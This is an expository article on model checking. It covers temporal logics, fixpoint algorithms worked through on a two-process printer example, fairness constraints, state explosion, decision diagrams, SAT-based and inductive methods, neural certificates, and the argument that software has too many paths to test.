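# Model checking: how it verifies computing systems, what its results mean, and how far it reaches into learned systems

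## What model checking is

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether a formal model of a computing system meets a precisely stated requirement. If the model violates the requirement, the method also produces a run of the model in which the failure occurs, which an engineer can follow step by step. Two pairs of researchers, one in the United States and one in France, devised the method independently in the early 1980s. Engineers now apply it to chip designs, network protocols, programs such as device drivers, and embedded controllers.

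### Why testing and hand-made proofs fell short

Programmers mostly look for errors by testing, which means running the program on some inputs and comparing the results with what they expected. Each test covers only one run, but testing can still work well for a program that does one thing at a time and always behaves the same way on the same input. Concurrent systems, in which several components run at once and exchange signals, are much harder to test because their behaviour depends on the order in which the components take their steps, and that order varies from run to run. An error that needs a rare ordering may never occur during testing, or may occur once and not recur when someone tries to reproduce it. In his chapter of Grumberg and Veith's *25 Years of Model Checking*, Edmund Clarke, one of the inventors of model checking, says this is the problem he set out to solve.

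The alternative in the 1970s was proof. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare had worked out axioms and rules with which a person could show, statement by statement, that a program computes what it should. This worked for small programs but hardly at all for large ones. E. Allen Emerson, Clarke's student and co-inventor, recalled in an interview with Communications of the ACM that one ended up with 15-page papers proving half a page of program correct. In his chapter for Grumberg and Veith, he compares the labour to adding up 100,000 thousand-digit numbers by hand, a task that is simple in principle but that nobody would get right. He also complained that when someone gets stuck on a proof, the rules don't help them tell whether the program is wrong or they have just not been clever enough to prove it correct. That is a serious gap, since most programs do contain errors.

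The older methods also did not fit programs that are meant to keep running. Floyd and Hoare's rules suited programs that take an input, compute and stop with an output, so "correct" could mean "stops with the right output". An operating system has no final output. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, pointed out that the classical approach had ignored programs of this kind, for which halting is a sign that something has gone wrong. An operating system should keep responding, for instance by eventually granting every request. This requirement concerns the order of events in a run that never ends.

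### States and paths

Someone has to describe a system as a graph before a machine can check it. Suppose two processes (running programs) share a printer. The code in each process that uses the printer is called its critical section, and if both processes are in their critical sections at once, their pages get mixed. Each process is always in one of three conditions: neutral (n) when it doesn't need the printer, trying (t) when it has asked for the printer and is waiting, and critical (c) when it is printing. It goes from n to t to c and back to n. Only one process moves at a time, and either may move next. The only rule for entry is that a trying process cannot become critical while the other process is critical.

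Here t1 means "process 1 is trying", c2 means "process 2 is critical", and so on. Two processes with three conditions each give nine combinations. The entry rule prevents c1 and c2 from holding together, which leaves eight combinations, with fourteen possible moves between them.

The result is a Kripke structure, which takes its name from the logician Saul Kripke. Formally it is a tuple M = (S, S0, R, L), where

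- S is a finite set of states (here the eight combinations);
- S0 is the set of initial states (here only the state with n1 and n2);
- R is the transition relation, a set of pairs (s, s′) such that the system can go from s to s′ in one step (here fourteen pairs);
- L is a labelling, which assigns to each state the basic facts that hold there.

R must be total, meaning that every state has at least one successor. Executions in a Kripke structure therefore never end, but a modeller can represent a program that stops by giving its last state an arrow back to itself. Where two arrows leave a state, R does not specify which one the system takes, and M assigns no probabilities to them.

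A path is an infinite sequence of states s0, s1, s2, … in which every step from one state to the next belongs to R. It represents one possible run. On one path of the printer example, process 1 asks, prints, returns to neutral and repeats this forever, while process 2 never moves. Even eight states allow infinitely many paths, so an algorithm cannot check them one by one. It can work on the graph instead, because the graph is finite.

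Pnueli had already described programs in much this way, as a set of states (possibly infinite), a transition relation and an initial state. He wrote that this description was general enough to fit robots, engineering systems and even biological systems, as long as they change in discrete steps.

### Requirements as formulas

The requirement also needs an exact form. Temporal logic supplies it, with a few operators for what holds when along a path.

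| Operator | Reading | Holds on the path s0, s1, s2, … when |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | p holds at s1 |
| F p | eventually | p holds at some state of the path, s0 included |
| G p | always | p holds at every state of the path |
| p U q | until | q holds at some state, and p holds at every state before it |

Many paths may start from one state, so there are also two path quantifiers. A means "on all paths from here" and E means "on at least one path from here". AF p therefore means that p is inevitable, and EF p means that p is possible.

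In CTL (computation tree logic), every temporal operator comes directly after one of the path quantifiers A or E. LTL (linear temporal logic) has no path quantifiers. An LTL formula describes a single path, and a structure satisfies it when all paths from the initial states do. Each logic can express properties that the other cannot. The CTL formula AG EF start means that a restart is possible from every state the system can reach. LTL has no equivalent, because a single path does not show which other paths were possible along the way. LTL can express the requirement that a process that is infinitely often ready to run does run infinitely often, which CTL cannot. Researchers have argued for decades about which logic is better for reasoning about programs.

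For the two processes, the obvious demand is that they never print at the same time:

AG ¬(c1 ∧ c2)

Here ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". On all paths, at every state, it is not the case that both processes are critical. Computer scientists call this mutual exclusion. A printer that never let anyone in would satisfy it perfectly, so a second requirement has to rule that out:

AG(t1 → AF c1)

The arrow means "implies", so the formula says that whenever process 1 is trying, it eventually becomes critical on every path from that point. With EF in place of AF, the formula would require only that process 1 always has some path to becoming critical, which still allows a run in which it waits forever. The AF version sets no deadline, so process 1 could wait a million steps before becoming critical and still satisfy it. Pnueli explicitly said that a requirement such as a response within ten milliseconds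 lay outside the two kinds of property he was treating.

Mutual exclusion is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. The second requirement is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. Pnueli called these invariance and eventuality, and he argued that the older notions of a correct program are special cases of them. One older notion, that a program never stops with a wrong answer, is an invariance. Another, that it eventually stops with a right answer, is an eventuality.

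A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, and here it consists of these two formulas. Whether it captures what people want from the system is a separate question, which Emerson calls the "pleasantness problem" and thinks comes before any mathematics.

M satisfies a formula f, written M ⊨ f, if f is true in every initial state. A model checker is a program that checks whether M satisfies f by searching the state graph. The main obstacle is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Joseph Sifakis, the French co-inventor of model checking, told Communications of the ACM that the possible answers are "yes", "no" and "I don't know".

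When the answer is "no", the checker usually also returns a counterexample, a run of the model that breaks the specification. If a programmer forgot the entry rule, for example, the checker could return the sequence (n1, n2), (t1, n2), (t1, t2), (c1, t2), (c1, c2), which ends with both processes printing. A finite stretch of a run is enough to show that a safety property like this one fails. A counterexample to a liveness property has to show that the good thing never happens, and in a finite graph it can do so with a path that enters a loop and repeats it forever. In the Turing lecture that Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis published as *Model Checking* (2009), Clarke writes that some people use model checkers only for the counterexamples. His own early checker did not produce any, and his student Michael Browne added the feature to a later one in 1984.

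### Where the method came from

Philosophers and linguists originally developed temporal logic to study how arguments in ordinary language depend on time. Several people had suggested applying it to programs before 1977, when Pnueli became the first to use it for concurrent programs. He still expected a person to construct the proofs, although his paper contains a theorem that a machine could in principle decide any formula of his logic for a finite-state system. Clarke reread the paper 29 years later and wondered whether Pnueli should be credited with inventing model checking, but he found no sign of an efficient algorithm in it. Emerson judges that the procedure Pnueli sketched would have been hopelessly slow.

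Clarke dates his own idea to January 1981. He had heard a conference paper on a branching-time logic, had trouble understanding its formulas, and spent several hours drawing Kripke structures and working out by hand which formulas were true in them. His first guess was often wrong. He began looking for an algorithm to do this for him, then realized that it could also check communication protocols, which engineers often specified as state machines. Emerson, who was writing a thesis on how to generate correct programs from CTL specifications, saw how to extend the algorithm to the whole logic. They presented the result at a workshop in May 1981 and published it as Clarke and Emerson (1982), *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic*. They argued that nobody needs to construct a proof for a concurrent system with finitely many states, because a machine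 can determine whether the system's state graph satisfies the formula.

Jean-Pierre Queille and Sifakis, in Grenoble, described essentially the same method in a June 1981 technical report and presented it in Turin in April 1982. Clarke learned of their work probably towards the end of 1982, and regards the two inventions as independent.

Marshall Brin, a Harvard undergraduate, programmed the first model checker, and his program handled fairness constraints incorrectly. These constraints are assumptions that exclude certain paths from the check, such as those on which one process never gets a turn. Clarke and Emerson discovered the mistake while demonstrating the checker to a visiting expert on protocols. As the mistake shows, a "yes" from any model checker also depends on the checker itself being correct.

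Emerson describes the initial reaction to model checking as mostly "confusion and disinterest". Logicians who worked on programs were used to asking whether a formula is true in at least one structure, or in all of them, and they found it uninteresting to ask whether it is true in one given structure. Clarke remembers that theoreticians found the idea trivial, while people who built systems found it too theoretical. Opinion changed as the checkers improved and began to find real errors. In 2007, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

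### Two senses of "model"

The word "model" in "model checking" comes from mathematical logic, where a structure is a model of a formula if the formula is true in it. To model check is to find out whether a structure M is a model of a formula f. Clarke, in Grumberg and Veith, says that people misunderstand the name when they take "model" in its dictionary sense, as a small-scale representation, and conclude that the method deals with an abstraction of the actual system.

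This is surely right about the name, but the eight-state graph is also a model in the dictionary sense, which is the usual one in the sciences. It stands for two real programs and a real printer, and it leaves out nearly everything about them, including the documents, the memory, the time each step takes and the chance of a paper jam. Clarke and Emerson's founding paper described its structures as abstractions that suppress detail irrelevant to synchronisation. Sifakis, in his part of the lecture by Clarke and colleagues, mostly uses the word in the scientific sense. He asks for models that represent a system faithfully, so that whatever one verifies of the model also holds of the real system. He thought that engineers could build such models fairly easily for hardware and with more difficulty for software, but that nobody yet knew how to build equally detailed models of software together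 with the hardware it runs on.

M can therefore be a model in two senses. It is a model of the formula if the formula is true in it, and a model of the system if it represents the system well enough. The algorithm determines whether M is a model of the formula. It takes M as given, so it doesn't check whether M represents the system well enough. To keep the two senses apart, it helps to say "M satisfies f" for the first and reserve "model" for the second.

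An engineer can interpret a "yes" from a model checker in three ways. The first is that she has learned a mathematical truth about the program, since a program, as Emerson holds, is a mathematical object with well-defined behaviour. The second is that she has learned a truth about an abstraction, and that this truth may not hold for the physical machine. The third is that she has obtained a hypothesis, part of an empirical theory of the system, which observed runs may support or refute.

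## How a model checker decides

A model checker for CTL computes the set of states in a Kripke structure M where a formula is true, which is possible because M is finite. M satisfies the formula if all the initial states are in that set.

In *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, Clarke, Emerson and Sistla build the set of states that satisfy a formula from the sets for its parts, shortest parts first. For example, AG(t1 → AF c1) requires that process 1 always gets the printer after asking for it. The program reads the sets for t1 and c1 from the labelling, then computes the sets for AF c1, t1 → AF c1 and the whole formula, in that order. For "not", "and" and "implies", it only has to look at each state on its own. The temporal operators take more work because they depend on later states.

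### Computing what is inevitable

AF p is true in a state if p is inevitable from there. That is the case if p already holds, or if p is inevitable from every successor. So the set Z of states where AF p is true satisfies the equation

Z = p ∨ AX Z

where AX Z is true in a state whose successors are all in Z. Mathematicians call a solution of such an equation a fixpoint, because putting Z into the right-hand side gives Z back.

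To find Z, the program starts with the states where p holds. In each further round it adds every state whose successors are all already in the set, and it stops when a round adds nothing. Every round before the last adds at least one state, so the process must end on a finite graph. Merz, in *An introduction to model checking*, gives the number of states as the upper limit on the number of rounds.

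The result is right. If a state enters the set in round k, counting the p-states as round 1, then every path from it reaches p within k − 1 steps. If a state never enters the set, p does not hold there, and at least one of its successors never enters either (otherwise the program would have added the state). That successor has such a successor too, and so on, which gives an infinite path on which p never holds.

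In the printer example, write tn for the state in which process 1 is trying and process 2 is neutral, and likewise for the other seven states. The fourteen transitions are:

| State | Successors |
|---|---|
| nn | tn, nt |
| tn | cn, tt |
| nt | tt, nc |
| cn | nn, ct |
| nc | nn, tc |
| tt | ct, tc |
| ct | nt |
| tc | tn |

To compute AF c1, the program starts with the set {cn, ct}. It can't add tn, because tn has tt as a successor and tt is not in the set. Similarly, it can't add tt because its successor tc is not in the set, and it can't add tc because its successor tn is not in the set. It can't add the other three states either, so the set remains {cn, ct}.

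The states tn, tt and tc block one another because they form a loop. In tn, process 1 has asked for the printer. Process 2 then asks as well, prints, and returns to neutral, which brings the system back to tn. The model allows this loop to repeat endlessly, so process 1 can wait forever.

The same loop shows why Z must be the least solution of the equation. The set {cn, ct, tn, tt, tc} is also a solution. In it, tn belongs because cn and tt do, tt because ct and tc do, and tc because tn does. But this reasoning is circular, and process 1 might never print. Starting from the p-states and adding a state only after the states that justify it are in the set rules out such circular reasoning.

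For EF c1, the program adds a state as soon as one successor is in the set, and it reaches all eight states.

AG works in the opposite direction. AG g is the greatest set Z with Z = g ∧ AX Z, so the program starts with all the states and removes those that don't belong. Here g is t1 → AF c1, which is false in tn, tt and tc. The first round removes those three. The second removes nn, nt and nc, because each has a successor among those three. The third removes cn and ct, and no states are left. The initial state nn has been removed, so the answer is "no".

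### Recording who asked first

Janicki (2025), in *Temporal Logic and Model Checking*, traces the failure to the state tt, which does not record which process started trying first. He fixes this by splitting tt into two states, which brings the total to nine. In tt(1), both processes are trying and process 1 started first. In tt(2), process 2 started first. Now tn leads to cn or tt(1), and nt leads to nc or tt(2). State tt(1) leads only to ct, and tt(2) leads only to tc. All other transitions stay the same.

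The set for AF c1 now grows:

| Round | States added | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cn, ct | process 1 is printing |
| 2 | tt(1) | its only successor is ct |
| 3 | tn | its successors are cn and tt(1) |
| 4 | tc | its only successor is tn |
| 5 | tt(2) | its only successor is tc |

A sixth round adds no states. The three left out, nn, nt and nc, form a loop in which process 1 never requests the printer. AF c1 is false in these states, but so is t1, and an implication with a false first half is true. So t1 → AF c1 is true in all nine states, and the requirement holds. The table also shows that process 1 waits at most four moves to print, even from tt(2), the worst case.

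### Finding the failing run

When a requirement fails, the checker looks for a path that makes its negation true. For a safety property such as AG ¬(c1 ∧ c2), it can simply visit the reachable states one by one until it finds a bad one. Merz explains that the search order affects which path the engineer sees. A depth-first search follows one path as far as it can before backing up, so when it reaches a bad state, its memory already contains a path from the start to that state. A breadth-first search tries all paths of one step, then all paths of two steps, and so on. It needs extra bookkeeping to recover the path, but it finds a shortest one, which makes the error easier to understand.

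When an AF formula fails, the checker can start from a state outside the computed set and keep moving to successors outside the set. Because there are finitely many states, it must eventually revisit one, which closes a loop. In the eight-state model this gives nn, tn, tt, tc and then tn again. An engineer reading this run can see that process 2 overtook process 1 in tt, which suggests how to fix the problem.

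### What CTL checking costs

Adding states round by round is simple but wasteful, because each round goes through the whole graph again. Merz puts the worst case at the cube of the number of states. Clarke and Emerson's original algorithm took time proportional to the square of the size of the structure. The 1986 article by Clarke and colleagues brought this down to

length of formula × (number of states + number of transitions)

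up to a constant factor. For AF p, their program does a single depth-first search that explores each state once and follows each transition at most once. If the search returns to a state that it is still exploring, it has found a loop without p, and AF p is false there. For the printer, the formula has five symbols (AG, →, t1, AF, c1) and the eight-state graph has 8 + 14 = 22 states and transitions, so the cost is on the order of 110 elementary steps. In the 1980s the program could check several hundred states in a matter of seconds, and its designers thought the method useful up to a few thousand.

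### Checking LTL with automata

This method doesn't work for LTL, because an LTL formula is true or false of a path, and many paths run through the same state. A checker also can't decide whether a formula is true of every path by checking each part separately. Every path of the printer model satisfies "process 1 eventually prints, or it never prints", but neither half is true of every path.

In *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification (Preliminary Report)*, Vardi and Wolper (1986) translated the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs satisfying it. Vardi explains in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic* that a program and a specification both describe sets of sequences over the same alphabet, so one can compare them as languages. The checker negates the formula and searches for a run of the model that satisfies the negation. Any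 such run shows that the model violates the requirement.

An ordinary finite automaton moves between locations as it reads a finite sequence, and accepts the sequence if it ends in an accepting location. Runs of a Kripke structure are infinite, so LTL checkers use Büchi automata, which accept an infinite sequence if they can pass through an accepting location infinitely often.

In LTL the printer requirement is G(t1 → F c1). Its negation says that at some point process 1 is trying and from then on never prints. An automaton with two locations can recognize this:

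- It starts in location 0 and may stay there whatever it reads. When it reads a state with t1, it may also move to location 1.
- Location 1 is the accepting one. The automaton stays there as long as it reads states without c1. If it reads a state with c1, it has no move, and this attempt to accept the run fails.

The automaton has a choice in location 0, and it accepts a run if any series of choices works.

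The checker then combines the model with the automaton by forming pairs of a model state and an automaton location. Both halves of a pair move together, with the automaton reading the state that the model is leaving. In the eight-state model, one sequence of pairs goes (nn, 0), (tn, 0), (tt, 1), (tc, 1), (tn, 1) and back to (tt, 1). The sequence ends in a cycle that is reachable from the start and passes through an accepting location, so the requirement fails. Dropping the locations from the pairs gives the counterexample, which is the same loop as before.

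An accepting cycle violates the requirement only if a run can reach it. In the nine-state model, (nn, 1), (nt, 1) and (nc, 1) also form an accepting cycle. But the automaton enters location 1 only after reading a state in which process 1 is trying. From any such state, process 1 prints before it returns to neutral, and printing stops the automaton. No run reaches the cycle, so the requirement holds.

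A checker can find accepting cycles with two nested depth-first searches. The first explores the pairs, and for each accepting pair it finds, the second looks for a path from that pair back to itself. Merz credits Courcoubetis and colleagues with a version that constructs pairs only as the search reaches them, so it may find an error long before it has built the whole product.

The running time is linear in the size of the model but exponential in the length of the formula. The exponential growth comes from the translation, because each location of the automaton has to record whether each part of the formula is supposed to be true from that point on. For n parts, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. In 1986 Clarke, Emerson and Sistla gave this kind of complexity as a reason to rule out linear-time logic and stay with CTL. Clarke and colleagues were less concerned about it in their Turing lecture,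 since formulas are usually short and models usually very large. Merz likewise finds that the size of the model is often the bigger problem in practice.

### Fairness constraints

A model often contains paths that its designer doesn't want to count. In the nine-state model, a process that starts printing has to stop within two moves. If we give each of the four printing states a transition back to itself, a process can print for any number of moves, and process 2 can print for ever in state tc. The set for AF c1 then stops growing at cn, ct, tt(1) and tn, so the requirement fails again, even though the rule about which process goes first still holds.

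Removing the new transitions would repair this, but then every print job would again have to end within two moves. A fairness constraint keeps the transitions and excludes the unwanted paths. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla add sets of states F1, …, Fk to the Kripke structure. A path is fair if it visits each of these sets infinitely often. The quantifier A now means "on all fair paths", and E means "on at least one fair path".

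The printer needs only one constraint, the set of states in which process 2 is not printing. A path that stays in tc forever visits this set only finitely often, so the checker now ignores it. On every remaining path process 2 eventually stops, the model moves to tn, and process 1 gets its turn. The verdict changes from "no" to "yes". The constraint still allows print jobs of any finite length.

Fairness had to go into the meaning of A and E because CTL, unlike LTL, can't express it. In LTL, a user can write "if the run is fair, then the requirement holds", which makes the formula longer but doesn't require changing the algorithm. For CTL, the program relies on the fact that a path in a finite graph must eventually remain in a part of the graph where every state can reach every other. A fair path starts from a state exactly when the state can reach such a part that contains at least one member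 of each Fi. Finding these parts takes linear time, and the total running time grows only by a factor equal to the number of constraints.

There are several notions of fairness between processes, and a run can be fair under one and unfair under another. The loop tn, tt, tc in the original eight-state model is a good test. Process 1 never moves on this loop, although it could move in tn and tt. It can't move in tc because process 2 has the printer.

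| Notion | What each process must do | Excludes the loop? | Verdict on AG(t1 → AF c1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | move infinitely often | yes | holds |
| Justice | move infinitely often, or be unable to move infinitely often | no | fails |
| Strong fairness | move infinitely often if it is able to move infinitely often | yes | holds |

To get a "yes" for the printer, a designer can either change the protocol so that it records which process asked first, or keep the old protocol and assume strong fairness. In the second case, whatever chooses between the two processes must satisfy that assumption. In this model, all three notions of fairness also require a neutral process to ask for the printer eventually, because it can always do so. The check therefore ignores runs on which a process has nothing more to print.

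Clarke, Emerson and Sistla tried their program on the alternating bit protocol, in which a sender and a receiver exchange messages over a channel that may lose or garble them. Each message carries a control bit, which lets the receiver recognize a repeated message and discard it. To model the unreliable channel, they allowed any transmission to turn into an error message. The resulting graph had 251 states. Three formulas required that sending and receiving strictly alternate and that the receiver get the bit that was sent. The program found all three false, because on some paths the channel ruins every retransmission. When they limited the check to paths on which new messages are ready to send infinitely often and messages arrive infinitely often, the program found all three true.

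These constraints assume that messages keep getting through, which is a good part of what one might have hoped to prove. The second check still establishes that the messages arrive in the right order and with the right content. The checker cannot determine whether a real channel satisfies the constraints.

### State explosion

Model checking can be slow even when its running time is linear in the size of the model, because the model can be enormously larger than the program it comes from. If a system has n processes with m states each, the combined graph may have mⁿ states. Data has the same effect. An n-bit counter has 2ⁿ states, so a single 32-bit counter has more than four billion. Clarke notes in his part of the Turing lecture that all model checkers have this problem.

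With three conditions per process, twenty processes sharing the printer have 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. The rule that only one may print at a time removes most of them, but 11,534,336 remain. Ten processes have only 6,144, so going from ten to twenty multiplies the number of states by almost 1,900. The model would have still more states if it recorded the order in which processes requested the printer.

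Merz used the model checker SPIN to measure the effect on a simple model of a lift. He checked two safety properties, that the lift never leaves the range of floors and that it never passes a floor where someone is waiting. He also checked a liveness property, that the lift eventually serves every request from the first floor.

| Floors | States, safety | Time, safety | States, liveness | Time, liveness |
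|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6,151 | 0.38 s | 8,769 | 1.10 s |
| 5 | 35,721 | 1.11 s | 52,052 | 9.59 s |
| 6 | 194,556 | 9.79 s | 288,395 | 76.64 s |

Each extra floor multiplies the number of states by five to six. The liveness check is slower throughout because it searches pairs of states and automaton locations, and here it must also respect a fairness assumption. Merz estimates that a checker that stores every state separately runs out of main memory somewhere beyond one million to ten million states. At this rate of growth, the lift model would reach that limit with eight floors.

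Users therefore tend to start with the smallest case and enlarge it until it is too large for the computer to check. Janicki calls this "finite or experimental induction". A protocol that passes with 10, 20 and so on up to 100 processes may still be incorrect for other numbers, because each check covers one model with a fixed number of processes.

A cleverer algorithm probably can't remove the problem altogether. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input, and PSPACE is the class it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. A short description of a concurrent system can encode any computation that fits in a polynomial amount of memory. If a checker could always decide such systems in time polynomial in the length of the description, it could solve every PSPACE problem in polynomial time, and the two classes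 would be the same. Nearly all researchers believe they differ, though nobody has proved it. This argument covers only the worst case, and many systems that engineers build are regular enough for a checker to store their states compactly or work on a smaller model.

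## Very large state spaces and the argument that software is too complex to verify

A checker that visits and stores each state separately can handle a few million states. Since the late 1980s, researchers have found ways to check far more without simplifying the model. These methods bear on a well-known philosophical argument that even a thousand-line program has too many paths for anyone to verify.

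### Sets of states as decision diagrams

A state of a digital system is a row of bits, so a Boolean formula over those bits can describe the set of states that make it true. In a system with 100 bits, the short formula "the first bit is 1" describes 2⁹⁹ states. The transition relation R is also a formula, over two copies of the bits, one for the current state and one for the next.

Clarke and colleagues recount that in the autumn of 1987 Kenneth McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, realised that a checker could do the whole round-by-round computation on formulas of this kind. He stored the formulas as ordered binary decision diagrams, which Randal Bryant had developed. Such a diagram is a flow chart that tests the bits one after another, always in the same order, and ends in "true" or "false". To keep the diagram small, the program stores only one copy of identical parts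 and drops any test that leads to the same place whatever its outcome. For a given order of the bits, each formula has only one fully reduced diagram, so the program can check whether a round added any states by comparing the diagrams from before and after it.

In the earlier example of a printer with twenty processes, each process can be represented by two bits, one for "trying" and one for "printing". If the diagram tests the processes one at a time, it only has to record whether any process tested so far is printing. Each process then needs at most four tests, and the whole diagram has 77. With ten processes, it has 37. Going from ten processes to twenty multiplies the number of states by almost 1,900 but only about doubles the size of the diagram.

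With this method McMillan and his colleagues verified examples with more than 10²⁰ states, and later refinements raised the figure above 10¹²⁰. The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty, because the time and memory needed depend on the size of the diagram. That size can depend heavily on the order of the tests. For the formula (a1 ∧ b1) ∨ (a2 ∧ b2) ∨ … ∨ (a20 ∧ b20), a diagram that tests a1, b1, a2, b2 and so on has 40 tests. A diagram that tests all the a's before any of the b's needs more than two million, because it has to keep track of all twenty a's at once. Finding a good order is hard, and some formulas have none. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a circuit that multiplies two n-bit numbers, where the diagram for the middle bit of the product grows exponentially with n whatever the order.

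### Skipping orderings that make no difference

Software poses a different difficulty because its processes mostly run without a common clock, so a model has to allow for every order in which they might take their steps. If ten processes each take one step and none affects the others, the steps can occur in 3,628,800 orders, which pass through 1,024 states in total and all end in the same state.

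Partial order reduction exploits this. Two events are independent if neither prevents the other and executing them in either order leads to the same state. A checker that detects independent events can follow one order and skip the rest. In the example, it visits 11 states instead of 1,024. The checker must also make sure that the requirement doesn't depend on the skipped states, and it must not keep postponing the same process forever.

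In the eight-state printer model, the two requests for the printer are independent because both orders lead from nn to tt. They are not independent in the nine-state model, where one order leads to tt(1) and the other to tt(2), so the repair that made the protocol fair also removed an opportunity for reduction. Several researchers developed versions of the method around the same time, and the model checker SPIN uses one of them.

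### Searching for short counterexamples

Bounded model checking gives up computing the full set of states. The checker picks a length k and writes a single formula that is true if and only if the model has a counterexample of that length. It passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for truth values that make a Boolean formula true. Clarke and colleagues set this out for requirements of the form F P, "P eventually holds". A counterexample is then a path that ends in a cycle and never reaches a state with P. If I is the formula for the initial states and v₀, …, vₖ stand for the bits of successive states, the parts are:

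- path(k) = I(v₀) ∧ R(v₀, v₁) ∧ … ∧ R(vₖ₋₁, vₖ)
- cycle(k) = R(vₖ, v₀) ∨ R(vₖ, v₁) ∨ … ∨ R(vₖ, vₖ)
- property(k) = ¬P(v₀) ∧ ¬P(v₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬P(vₖ)

The first formula requires the states to form a path from an initial state, the second requires a transition from the last state back to a state on the path, and the third requires P to be false in every state on the path. The solver looks for values that make all three true. The search starts with k = 1 and tries larger values until it finds a counterexample or runs out of time or memory.

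For the eight-state printer model and the requirement F c1, there is no solution for k = 1, because neither tn nor nt leads back to nn or to itself. For k = 2, the solver can choose nn, nt and nc. State nc leads back to nn, and process 1 is not printing in any of the three states, so process 1 never prints on this run.

Deciding whether a Boolean formula has a solution is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all formulas. But SAT solvers have become very good at the formulas that come up in practice. Clarke and colleagues report an example from Armin Biere, a circuit with 9,510 latches (one-bit memory cells) and 9,499 inputs. It has up to 2⁹⁵¹⁰ states, a number with 2,863 digits. The formula had four million variables and twelve million clauses, and the solver found the shortest bug, of length 37, in 69 seconds.

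If the solver finds no counterexample up to some k, there may still be a longer one. A 32-bit counter that starts at 0, adds 1 at each step and fails when it reaches its highest value first fails after 4,294,967,295 steps, so a bounded check up to a million steps would find nothing wrong. For a safety property, the checker could stop at the diameter of the graph, which is the largest number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the shortest path, because any reachable bad state can be reached within that many steps. But the diameter is hard to compute, and for the counter it is no smaller than the length of the failing run.

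### From bounded search to proof

Induction can establish a safety property for runs of every length. Suppose a three-bit register starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, so it cycles through 0, 2, 4 and 6. The requirement P is that the register does not hold 5. For ordinary induction, a solver checks that P is true initially and that every successor of a state satisfying P also satisfies P. The second check fails because 3 satisfies P and leads to 5. The register can never hold 3, but the check includes unreachable states.

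In k-induction the solver may assume more. The method checks that P is true in the first k states of every run, and that any k successive states with P have only successors with P. In the example, k = 4 is enough. The register could get to 5 only through 7, 1 and 3, and the state before 7 is 5, where P is false. If the register may also keep its value for a step, it can stay at 3 for any number of steps before moving to 5, so no k works. Requiring all the states on the path to be different solves this. For every finite model that satisfies P, some k then works, though it may be far too large to use.

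It is often better to find a stronger property that ordinary induction can prove. "The register holds an even number" is true initially, every step preserves it, and it implies that the register doesn't hold 5. A formula with these three features is called an inductive invariant. Clarke and colleagues mention induction and interpolation as ways to turn bounded search into proof, but in 2009 they still regarded this problem as open.

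Interpolation derives an invariant from a failed search for bugs. Once the solver has shown that no run of up to k steps reaches a failure, the checker splits the formula after the first step. The first part describes the states reachable in one step, and the second describes a failure within the remaining k − 1 steps. The two parts contradict each other, so by a theorem of the logician William Craig there is a formula J that follows from the first part, contradicts the second, and uses only the bits they share, which are those of v₁. The checker can extract J from the solver's proof. In the example, the first part is "v₁ = 2", and J might be "the last bit is 0". The checker adds the states in J to the initial states and repeats the procedure until it adds nothing new, at which point it has an invariant. If the enlarged set leads to a failure, J may have included too many states, and the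 checker tries again with a larger k.

IC3, a later algorithm, maintains a sequence of formulas F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on instead of writing out long runs. F₀ describes the initial states, and each Fᵢ includes at least all states reachable within i steps. If the solver finds a state in the latest formula that leads to a failure in one step, such as 3 in the example, IC3 looks for a predecessor of that state in the previous formula, then for a predecessor of the predecessor in the formula before that, and so on. If this search reaches an initial state, the property is false. If it reaches a state with no predecessor in the previous formula, IC3 excludes that state and tries to exclude many similar ones by ignoring some of the bits. For example, 3 is 011 in binary. Since no even number leads to an odd one, IC3 can ignore the first two bits and exclude every number whose last bit is 1. When two neighbouring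 formulas become equal, the formula they share is an inductive invariant.

These methods prove safety properties. They can also check liveness properties if the model saves a copy of its state at an arbitrary moment. The checker then reports a failure if the model can return to the saved state without the required event happening in between.

### Certificates from trained networks

An inductive invariant is a certificate of correctness, because anyone with a solver can check its three features without knowing how it was found. A liveness property can also have a certificate, which is a rule that assigns a whole number to each state so that the number falls at every step until the good event happens. In the nine-state printer model, the states tt(1), tn, tc and tt(2) can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the states in which process 1 is printing can be numbered 0. Every move from the four waiting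 states lowers the number. Since a whole number can't fall below zero, process 1 eventually prints.

Finding a certificate is usually much harder than checking one, but a trained network can do the finding. In neural model checking, researchers train a small network on sampled runs until its output falls in the required way. A solver then searches all the states for a step that breaks this pattern. Any such step is added to the training data, and if there is none, the solver has proved the property. For a general LTL requirement, the network assigns a number to each pair of a model state and an automaton location. The number must never rise, and it must fall each time the automaton passes through its accepting location, so the automaton can pass through that location only finitely many times.

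The network doesn't have to be reliable for this, because the solver rejects bad certificates and a rejection only wastes time. But the solver has to analyze the network's arithmetic along with the system, which limits how large the network can be.

### The path-count argument

Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, argue that nobody can know how errors are distributed in a program of more than a few hundred lines. A conditional statement sends a program one way if some condition holds and another way if it doesn't, and they estimate that typical software has one in every ten lines. Each conditional statement doubles the number of paths from the beginning of the program text to the end, so a program of 1,000 lines has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰. At one test per second, testing them all would take about 10¹³ times the age of the universe.

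Faster testing doesn't help much. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, also consider a machine that runs each test in the time light takes to travel one metre. It would still need about 10⁴ lifetimes of the universe to finish. They set the practical limit at about 10⁸ paths, which they equate with 300 lines. (Thirty branches give about 10⁹ paths, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) Much scientific software has more than 50,000 lines.

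They conclude that we know nothing about how a program behaves on the paths we haven't tested. An airbag controller doesn't need tests for speeds above 300 miles per hour, but they think every path must be tested in a pacemaker. They say that manufacturers keep pacemaker software very simple for this reason.

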